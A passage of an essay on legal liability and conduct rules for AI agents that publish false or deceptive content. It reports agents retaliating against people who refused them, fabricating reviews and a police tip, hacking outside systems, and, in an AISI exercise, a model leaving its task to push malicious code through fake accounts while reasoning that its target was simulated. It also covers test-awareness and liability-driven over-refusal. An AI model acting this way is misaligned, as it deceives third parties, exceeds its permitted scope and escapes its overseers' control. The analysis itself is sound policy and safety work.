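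The harder problem is finding someone with a reason to sue. If 8,000 shoppers each overpay by $15, together they lose $120,000, but no one would hire a lawyer to recover $15. A regulator could act for them, or they could join a class action. A rival mattress maker that lost sales could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, which doesn't generally require proof that the advertiser meant to deceive. The company and the firm could then argue over their shares of the loss. A company that paid a bonus for each five-star review should bear a good part of it, even if the company never saw the AI agent. The developer of the agent software should bear little, unless it sold a feature for creating fake customers.

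The third case starts with a true statement. A bakery closes for a day to repair an oven, and an AI agent that posts local news reports the closure. A second AI agent adds that health inspectors had visited, and a third adds a claim about rats. Within two days, 300 AI agents, each with a different operator, have posted some version of the story, and the bakery loses $90,000 in sales.

The operators didn't agree on anything, so the bakery can't sue them as conspirators. The simulated campaign accounts that Orlando and colleagues studied at least had a common goal. Repeating a libel traditionally counts as publishing it, but Section 230 protects American users who pass on what somebody else provided, so operators whose AI agents only reposted the story are probably immune. Operators whose agents added the inspectors or the rats aren't immune, at least for those details. AI agents often rewrite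 what they pass on, so a court would have to decide when a paraphrase becomes a new statement.

Suppose 30 of the 300 AI agents added something false. Customers won't remember which post put them off, so a court might treat the $90,000 as a single loss. Joint liability would then let the bakery collect all of it from any one of the 30 operators, even a student whose posts had 50 readers. California's Supreme Court took a fairer approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken a drug in pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made it, so the court divided the damages among the manufacturers by market share. By analogy, an operator whose AI agent accounted for 2% of the readers would owe 2% of the loss, or $1,800.

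The analogy is imperfect because the drug was the same whoever made it, while a story about rats does more damage than one about an inspection. Suing 30 people for sums like $1,800 would also cost more than it brought in. The bakery would do better to find something the AI agents had in common. If most of them ran on the same software, and its default instructions were to "add context" to popular posts, the developer could have prevented most of the embellishment with one change.

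### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a general test that puts the loss on whichever party is best placed to compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. With AI agents, the operator knows what the agent is for and can restrict what it posts. The agent's developer can learn from thousands of users and change a default setting for all of them. A platform sees the complaints but usually gets involved only after the post is up.

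Judge Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose an approval step costs an operator $200 a year, mostly in time, and that without it there is a 1% chance each year of a post that does $50,000 of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500 a year, so the step is worthwhile if it stops more than 40% of such posts.

A court can use the formula to decide whether the operator was careless, but his behavior depends on how much he expects to pay. If only one victim in ten can find him, he expects to pay $50 a year. Skipping the approval step saves him $200, so he comes out $150 ahead, while the victims who can't find him bear the other $450.

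The next table shows how different rules change the result, assuming that the approval step stops every harmful post and that a victim wins if they find the defendant.

| Rule | Expected payments per AI agent each year, without the step | Does the payer gain from the $200 step? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages, and every victim finds the operator | $500, from the operator | Yes |
| Ordinary damages, and one victim in ten finds the operator | $50, from the operator | No |
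| Tenfold damages, one in ten | $500, from the operator | Yes |
| Tenfold damages, one in ten, and the operator has only $60,000 | $60, from the operator | No |
| Strict liability for the agent-software developer, and eight victims in ten find it | $400, from the developer | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance, one in ten | $50, from the insurer, which adds it to the premium | No |
| Compulsory insurance with a policy number on every account, nine in ten | $450, from the insurer, which adds it to the premium | Yes |

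Multiplying damages is the most direct remedy. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that an injurer who escapes liability nine times in ten should pay ten times the harm when he is caught. Damages of more than four times the harm would be enough to make this operator take the precaution. But most hobbyists don't have $500,000, and the threat of such an award gives them another reason to hide.

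Constitutional law also restricts the multiplier. Under *Gertz*, a claimant must prove actual malice to win punitive damages for defamation, at least when the statement concerns a public matter. The multiplier therefore would not apply to merely careless operators, the ones whose behaviour it should change.

Making the agent-software developer strictly liable works better in one respect, because a developer with a business and an address is easier to find. If 10,000 people run its software, the expected harm is $5 million a year, and the developer expects to pay for $4 million of it. It would therefore spend $300,000 on adding an approval step, even if the inconvenience drove some customers away. Operators would still spend $2 million worth of time on approvals, leaving a net saving of $2.7 million.

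Strict liability also affects how many people run AI agents. If the approval step stopped only 80% of the harm, each agent would still do $100 of expected damage a year. Under a negligence rule, the victims would bear that loss, because everybody had been careful. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay about $80 of it and would add that to the price. Someone who gained only $50 a year from an agent would then give it up, which is a good result if the agent does $100 of harm.

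The drawback is that careful and careless operators would pay the same price unless the developer could tell them apart. An operator who knew that the developer would pay might stop reading posts. Letting the developer recover part of the damages from careless operators would reduce this problem, but only for operators it could trace.

Compulsory insurance solves the problem of operators who can't pay, but it doesn't help victims who can't find the operator. If only one victim in ten claims, an insurer has little reason to charge more for an AI agent whose posts nobody checks. Motor insurance works partly because number plates make cars traceable. An AI agent's account could similarly show a policy number, so that a victim could claim without learning the operator's name. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which the insurance industry funds, compensates people hurt by drivers nobody can trace.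 A similar fund could compensate victims of untraceable AI agents, but charging every operator the same levy would give none of them a reason to be careful.

Insurers may not want to cover this liability. An ordinary American home policy usually covers bodily injury and property damage but not libel, unless the owner buys extra coverage. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. If a legislature required insurance before insurers could estimate the risk, it might in effect ban hobby projects.

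In the bakery's case, by contrast, the developer should act. Suppose such a rumour is the only risk, and one occurs among these 300 AI agents every ten years. The expected harm is $9,000 a year, while 300 approval steps would cost $60,000, so no operator is careless by Hand's test. If changing the software's default instruction cost its developer $2,000 a year and prevented half of these rumours, it would avoid $4,500 of expected harm a year. A court that examined each operator separately would find none of them at fault and would overlook the developer's change, the only precaution here worth its cost.

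### American proposals in autumn 2026

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", and that David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, also thinks existing liability law works better than regulation. This approach appeals because courts can deal with harms no regulator predicted and companies can choose their own precautions.

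For deceptive media, this policy depends on law that often doesn't make creators liable. Mark Walters sued OpenAI over an invented accusation and lost, and product liability generally excludes the kind of harm he alleged. A lawsuit also needs a claimant who has suffered a loss. When Anthropic disclosed that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, the police would have had little to sue for, since their filter had caught it. The administration therefore had to fall back on something close to a rule. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but the instruction wasn't binding.

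On 29 September AI executives signed a commitment to safety values that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but a person defamed by an AI agent can't enforce a moral commitment in court.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in response to incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, such as the attack on Hugging Face that began in an OpenAI test. Federal hacking law is hard to apply to such cases. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at the companies had told the software to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that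 if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like a confession.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to add separate tests for operators and developers. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its AI agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The bill would allow civil and criminal penalties, and both the federal government and state attorneys general could bring cases.

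The operator's test is less clear. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes it as knowingly running an AI agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss. Recklessness in law usually means being aware of a risk and ignoring it, so judging whether the software was reckless would bring back the problem the bill is meant to solve. Roll Call describes the plan as liability for reckless deployment, which makes more sense because a person deploys the agent.

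The bill wouldn't cover most deceptive media. MJ Rathbun had its own blog and the kettle seller's AI agent had a login, so neither had to break into anything to publish. A site's terms may forbid fake accounts, but breaking those terms probably isn't hacking after the Supreme Court's narrow reading of the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The bill would apply if an AI agent took over a real nurse's account and posted the review under her name.

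Its test for developers could still guide a law on false statements. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its software published damaging accusations and it failed to add reasonable safeguards. That is a negligence standard, so *Gertz* would allow it when the claimant is a private person. Developers would also find it harder to plead ignorance as incidents accumulated. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, makes this argument about hacking and thinks only the first company it happened to could say it didn't know. *Walters* limits the argument, because general awareness that the model invented things wasn't enough to show negligence in that case. But a claimant who could point to a cheap and specific safeguard, such as requiring approval for posts about named people, would have some of the evidence Walters lacked.

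In early October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the CLAIM Act, a draft bill on strict liability for developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, which would include people like Shambaugh who never bought or used the software.

Whether the CLAIM Act would apply to deceptive media depends on which harms it covers. It would not help the architect or the bakery if it covered only physical injury. Even if it covered damage to reputation, *Gertz* would block most claims that relied on strict liability. The Act could help most in the mattress case, if it covered financial loss. Fake reviews are misleading advertising, so the developer would have no similar constitutional defence.

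Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would address defamation more directly. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the draft covers reputational and financial harm and would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable. According to a summary from Blackburn's office, deployers would be liable only if they substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it, much as under the AI LEAD Act. The surveyor had done neither, so the architect would still have to bring an ordinary defamation claim against him.

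A new federal law could also remove a protection for victims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it might displace California's ban on arguing that an AI system caused the harm by itself. General defamation law would be more likely to survive because it isn't an AI law.

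Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation that covers liability. These drafts may therefore matter more as models for new bills than as bills themselves.

### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Opponents of wider developer liability worry first about cost. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the AI LEAD Act and a companion bill would set back American AI and the economy. Several Republicans at the September hearing raised a related concern about falling behind China. A large company could absorb the legal bills and raise its prices, while a small competitor might close after one lawsuit.

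Supporters reply that without strict liability, victims bear the costs instead. Victims are also badly placed to prove what went wrong inside an AI model. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would spare them from proving a defect, but only for catastrophic harm, and only in claims against companies that train or control frontier models. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm would likewise confine strict liability to serious physical injury and death. These limits answer much of the objection about cost, but they also exclude the architect, the mattress buyers and the bakery. The most defensible versions of strict liability therefore offer almost nothing to people harmed by ordinary false posts.

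Open-source developers have a different complaint, because they can't raise the price of something they give away, see what users do with it, or switch it off. An exemption like the European directive's solves the problem for volunteers, but large companies also release models for anyone to download. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, a frontier developer counts as the manufacturer unless somebody alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Users are known to strip the safety limits out of downloadable models, so a company might struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. It could have to pay for harm caused by changes it couldn't prevent, or it could stop releasing models.

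Strict liability could also make models refuse too much. Suppose a model company earns two cents from each post that names a person, and one such post in 100,000 does $50,000 of harm. Its expected liability is 50 cents a post. The company would stop its model from writing about named people, even if readers gained $5 from the average post by learning which builders to avoid, because it earns almost nothing extra when an accusation is true. Supporters can answer that the company could charge more for risky uses, but that works only if customers will pay for a benefit that goes mostly to their readers.

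Some policy proposals would instead protect developers from liability in exchange for precautions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares ordinary liability with this kind of immunity and with no-fault compensation. The RISE Act of 2025, a Senate bill (text on congress.wiki), would make a developer's immunity depend partly on keeping its documentation current. The developer would have 30 days to update it after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure, and could lose immunity for later harm caused by a delay. A rule like this might get companies to admit early that their AI agents attack people who obstruct them. But the architect doesn't read model documentation, and immunity would leave her with one fewer party to sue.

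For false posts, a duty of reasonable care on the agent-software developer avoids most of these difficulties. The developer would have to make approval the default for posts about named people, or show why that was unreasonable, but it wouldn't be liable for every error that got through. A careful operator could still publish a true complaint about a builder by reading and approving it. An operator who switched off the approval step would become the main defendant, because he had given up the easiest protection available and the software's records would show when he did it.

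## What rules should AI agents themselves follow?

A rule of conduct for AI agents can stop a false post before anyone reads it, whereas a court can act only afterward, and only if the victim can find somebody to sue and afford a lawyer. The rule also works when nobody can trace the operator, because a rule that a developer trains into a model or writes into agent software applies to every AI agent that runs on it.

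Nobody can punish an AI agent for breaking a rule, so in practice the rules bind the people who build and run it. Their responsibility can be overlooked. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) discuss the official inquiries into the attack on Hugging Face that began in an OpenAI test. They warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, and neglect the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made, risk making the company's defence for it. A developer could similarly misuse a published rule against false accusations by blaming the model for each breach. The rule should count in the developer's favour only if the developer checked whether its AI agents followed it.

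### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. It covers Anthropic's general-access models. Some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it, according to the web version (Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution*). OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". It ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' instructions above users'. Many of its rules are defaults that businesses or users can change.

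According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, operators and users. Goffman and agency law use the word differently. A shopper who reads the night nurse's kettle review isn't a principal in Anthropic's sense, and neither was Scott Shambaugh.

| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Claude should almost never lie to or deceive anyone it interacts with, even with a white lie or a misleading choice of true facts | By default, the model shouldn't mislead the user |
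| Impersonation | Claude may take on a persona that an operator designs, but not to make people think they are dealing with a human | The model may play characters; OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit impersonation |
| Disclosing that it is an AI | Claude should never deny being an AI to somebody who sincerely asks | The default against misleading users covers a false answer |
| People who aren't the user | Claude shouldn't deceive or harm third parties on behalf of those who instruct it | The model shouldn't break the law, and should limit the side effects of its actions |

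Whom an honesty rule protects matters a good deal for deceptive media. The nurse's review misleads shoppers, not the kettle seller, who is the user. OpenAI's default doesn't mention shoppers, so a model that follows the Model Spec would have to reject the review on other grounds, such as the law against fake reviews. Anthropic's rule on third parties covers shoppers directly. Anthropic also wants Claude to hold what it does unprompted to a higher standard than what it is asked to do, and that standard would apply to the nurse, whom nobody asked the agent to invent.

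The rules on disclosure suit conversation better than publishing, because they mostly depend on somebody asking. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. A model could get a perfect score and still run a blog under a human name, since people who read a blog post rarely ask what wrote it.

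### When is a false statement only a performance?

Anthropic's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, which are statements Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. They don't cover a persuasive essay or a role that a user has asked it to play, just as a novelist who writes "I have worked nights for two years" in a nurse's voice hasn't lied to anyone. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a blog commentary by thezvi, reports that Anthropic calls the exempt statements "performative assertions", and gives playing devil's advocate as an example.

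Writing in the voice of an invented character is honest when the audience knows it is a performance. In a chat, the audience is the person who asked for the performance, so they know. When an AI agent publishes what it writes, other readers may not. For example, if a seller's agent posts a testimonial from an invented nurse, the seller could tell that it was made up, but shoppers would take it as evidence about the product. Before publishing a performance, an agent should therefore consider whether its readers will recognize it as one, even if its operator already does.

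Ghostwriting is acceptable if somebody adopts the text, as a minister does by reading out an aide's speech. The same applies when an AI system drafts the speech. But if an AI agent posts under the minister's name and the minister never sees the post, the public believes that a person has vouched for something no person has read. One easy way to prevent this is for the agent to show the minister the text before posting, so that the minister can adopt it.

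Public relations is harder, because a press release leaves out whatever would hurt the client. Readers allow for that when they know who is speaking. Few people would call a release under the kettle company's name deceptive for praising the kettle and omitting its noisy lid, as long as each claim is true. The same sentences under a nurse's name would mislead, because readers wouldn't make that allowance. So an AI agent can argue one side in public if it shows whose side it is on. It still can't invent facts, because readers of a press release discount its emphasis but expect its facts to be real.

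### Building AI agents to obey the law

Developers could avoid writing a new code of ethics by training AI agents to follow existing law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, worry about AI agents that obey orders to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. They propose that AI agents should refuse such orders and be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, starting with high-stakes uses such as government and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. In a shorter version, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them any public power.

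The proposal depends on the unusual legal idea that AI agents could have legal duties without the rights of legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent for something similar in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that lack legal personality. Developers wouldn't need to wait for legislation, because they can already train a model to refuse to do what the law forbids a person to do.

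This would have helped in some of the cases where no human had the guilty mind that a crime requires. A law-following AI agent should not have sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It should also have refused to write the night nurse's review, so no court would have to decide whether the seller or his software wrote it.

The idea works much less well for defamation. Defamation law is mostly civil, so it falls outside the core that O'Keefe and colleagues would start with, and nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether an accusation is defamatory. "The council officer took a bribe" is lawful if it is true, so an AI agent that doesn't know whether it is true can't know whether posting it is legal.

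Setting a threshold for how likely a post is to be unlawful doesn't solve this. If the AI agent refused only posts that were at least 90% likely to be unlawful, it would publish an accusation with a 30% chance of being false. If the developer lowered the threshold to 5%, the agent would refuse accusations with a 10% chance of being false, even though nine in ten of those would be true. The public would lose a lot of accurate reporting on bad builders and corrupt officials. It would be better to have the agent look for evidence until the chance of error is small, which doesn't depend on predicting a judgment.

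Fault adds a second difficulty, since whether a false sentence is lawful can depend on how careful the publisher was. If the sentence is about a private person, the AI agent more or less has to take reasonable care, but the law doesn't specify what that involves for software. If it is about a politician in the United States, the actual malice test gives the agent even less guidance, because courts never meant it as advice on how to check a story.

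Defamation law also varies by country. American claimants generally have to prove that a statement was false, while in England the defendant has to prove that it was true. People in both countries can read the same blog. An AI agent that followed English law everywhere would drop accusations that an American newspaper could safely print. If it followed American law everywhere, it would expose a British operator to claims they might lose.

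### Five rules for publishing, and some hard cases

The cases on record suggest more specific rules for an AI agent that addresses the public:

1. Say that you are an AI and on whose behalf you act.
2. Don't invent sources or people.
3. Check factual claims about named individuals, and get a person's approval before posting them.
4. Correct errors, and retract what the evidence doesn't support.
5. Stop when somebody refuses.

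The kettle review would have broken the first two rules. The attack on Shambaugh would have broken all of them except perhaps the ban on inventing people, since MJ Rathbun presented invented details as fact but didn't invent any witnesses.

Disclosing whom an AI agent acts for is hardest when its operator needs anonymity. Suppose a hospital clerk has documents showing that managers falsified waiting times, and she uses an AI agent to publish them. She would lose her job if her name appeared on the post. The agent could instead say that it is an AI acting for an unnamed staff member. Readers would then know what kind of source they were dealing with and could decide how much to trust the documents. The agent must not invent a different identity for her, such as a retired surgeon, because readers would give the claim a surgeon's authority.

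The AI agent itself might also reveal the clerk's identity, if it knows or can work out who she is and mentions it while trying to be transparent. When AISI ran OpenClaw in a sealed test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures. The disclosure rule therefore needs an explicit exception for the operator's name, and the clerk would be wise to keep her name out of the agent's files.

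A rule against making anything up would shut down an AI agent that runs a parody account of a town's mayor, because the agent has to invent quotations. The rule should ban only inventions that readers would take as evidence. In thezvi's own code of honesty, a false statement made as a joke is acceptable if it is harmless and the listener learns the truth within a few minutes. A friend can meet that condition in conversation, but a post can't reliably do so, because somebody may copy it without the account's name and pass it on for years. A parody AI agent should state in the post itself that it is a joke, so that a screenshot will include the label. Satirists may object that a label spoils the effect. The First Amendment limits what governments may require of them, as California found with its election-video laws, but a company that sells agent software can adopt whatever default it likes.

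Changing a source's name is different from inventing a source, because a real person still made the claim. If the clerk's documents quoted a patient, the AI agent could call him "Peter" if it said that this wasn't his real name.

The rule on named individuals requires both checking and approval because each covers a weakness in the other. The AI agent's checks can fail because a model that can invent a fact can also invent the source that confirms it. Human approval can be careless, and MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have approved the attack without reading past the title. An approval step would still have changed the operator's legal position, because they could no longer have said that the software published the attack without them. The software could make careless approval a little harder by showing each claim about a person next to the evidence for it, with a blank space where there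 is none.

The hospital clerk can easily satisfy this rule by reading and approving the post herself. Checking the accusation is more awkward, because asking the managers to respond, as a reporter would before printing it, might reveal who had the documents. The AI agent could first check the figures against public records and limit the post to what the documents show. "The log records 40 patients as seen within four hours, and their files show longer waits" is safer than "the manager is a fraud" and more useful to an inspector.

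If the clerk's employer runs the AI agent instead, and the agent comes across the false figures while preparing a report, it would need approval from the people it would accuse. Anthropic's constitution rules out, for now, letting the agent go to the press or the police on its own, because the company doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough and mistakes could be serious. The false tip in Philadelphia supports that view. The agent could refuse to write the false report and tell whoever assigned the work why. That leaves some wrongdoing hidden that a brave employee would have exposed. But it seems the right choice while models still invent facts, because an agent that reports crimes unprompted would accuse some innocent people, and it could do so in thousands of workplaces at once.

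A correction belongs on the page that contains the error. MJ Rathbun's apology didn't meet that standard, because readers who followed a link to the attack would have seen only the accusation. AI agents also have to handle dishonest complaints. A builder with an accurate bad review will insist that it is false, and an agent trained to be agreeable may delete it. The agent could mark the disputed sentence while it checks the complaint against its evidence, remove the sentence if the evidence doesn't support it, and pass the dispute to a person if it can't tell. None of this can happen if the operator has switched the agent off and left the blog up, so the operator should provide an address that a human reads.

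Whether an AI agent should stop when somebody refuses depends on what that person had the right to refuse. Stopping at every refusal would be a terrible rule for a reporter, because officials refuse to answer questions all the time and a refusal is often the story. Shambaugh and his colleagues had the right to decide what code went into their library, but not to be free from criticism. MJ Rathbun should therefore have accepted the rejection, or told its operator, who could decide whether to appeal. The operator could also have written a signed post calling the policy on AI-written code shortsighted. The rule should prohibit an AI agent from getting around a refusal by opening a second account, recruiting others to apply pressure or going after the person who refused, but it needn't prohibit a human from complaining.

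### An AI agent that would not take no for an answer

The best evidence on whether models follow rules like these under pressure comes from a security exercise in July 2026. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The exercise was also faulty because, Cyber Daily reports, AISI had set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

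In the worst of the runs, Mythos 5 went outside the exercise to a real software project. It submitted malicious code and, according to AISI (2026), created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. The fake accounts were deceptive media because they made one AI agent look like several people who wanted the change. AISI hadn't told the model not to deceive people. It said in Cyber Daily that it hadn't previously been clear that models needed such instructions after alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends.

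In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tried to find out why. During the original run, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it may have been mistaken about who was real. The researchers replayed the run from just before the attack, with software simulating the internet so that nothing could reach anyone. The model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, and the researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

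With all 16 additions in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

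An explicit prohibition therefore helped a great deal, but facts from which the model should have inferred the prohibition didn't help at all. This suggests that a publishing rule such as "don't open extra accounts" will work better than a general hope that the AI agent will consider other people. It also means that a developer can't test a rule by asking the model about it. Five of the other six models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared also often kept attacking in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on how the researchers worded the question.

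The model's reasoning also included bad arguments for going ahead. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect. Anthropic found the same bias in separate incidents, along with a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

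This is a serious problem for any rule with an exception that the AI agent applies to itself. A model that can reason its way into treating a maintainer as a character in an exercise might also treat an invented accusation as obvious satire, or a refusal as coming from somebody with no right to refuse. The exceptions in the hard cases above are reasonable, but a person should decide whether they apply, at least when the post names somebody.

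Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. The most recent Claude models almost never did, but this may not be progress, because they were also far more likely than Mythos 5 to write in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. Hernandez Delgado had warned of "performative compliance", in which an AI agent obeys the law while somebody is testing it and stops when oversight weakens. These results fit that worry but don't confirm it. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

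All of these experiments concern computer security. Their rates of attempted break-ins don't show how often an AI agent would make false accusations in a blog post about a reviewer, where the incentives are different.

### Can training make the rules carry over?

A developer can't train a model on every post it might write, so the rules have to carry over to situations that weren't in the training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways to do this on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behaved well also helped.

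Training directly on cases that resembled the test was less useful, because it raised the model's score on that test but didn't improve its behaviour in separate audits. A developer who wants to prevent attacks on reviewers should be wary of training only on rejected code submissions, since the model might learn to accept those rejections but still retaliate when a planning application is refused. Explaining to the model why people shouldn't suffer for saying no seems more promising.

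These results are encouraging but narrow. The study used older models, and its main test used fictional dilemmas. Mythos 5, by contrast, went wrong on a long, difficult task with an apparently impossible goal. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to such tasks than to direct questions. Nobody has published a comparable test of whether an AI agent that has run unsupervised for three days will check its facts before posting a grievance on its blog.

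Agent software can enforce some of the rules without relying on the model's training. It can hold every post until a person approves it, limit the agent to one account and label every post as AI-written. Because these controls run outside the model, it can't bypass them unless it has another way to publish. Similarly, AISI now wants the environment in its own tests to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Truthfulness is harder to enforce from outside, because software can detect a name in a post much more easily than a falsehood.

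### Operators who remove the rules

Operators control much of what an AI agent reads before it acts. The combative lines in MJ Rathbun's personality file, for example, worked against any training to accept a refusal. Companies that sell access to a model can close an operator's account or set rules that operators can't change. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't let operators make its model deny being an AI. Neither measure stops an operator who downloads a model and runs it at home, since they can retrain it, delete the approval step and remove the AI label.

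Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Writing a plausible attack on a stranger takes much less skill than those tasks, so a determined harasser gains little by waiting for better models.

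*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the document, holds that such rules still matter despite capable open models. For deceptive media, the best reason to agree is that careless operators, such as the kettle seller, tend to leave the default settings alone. A default rule would therefore reach most of them, even if a determined harasser could remove it.
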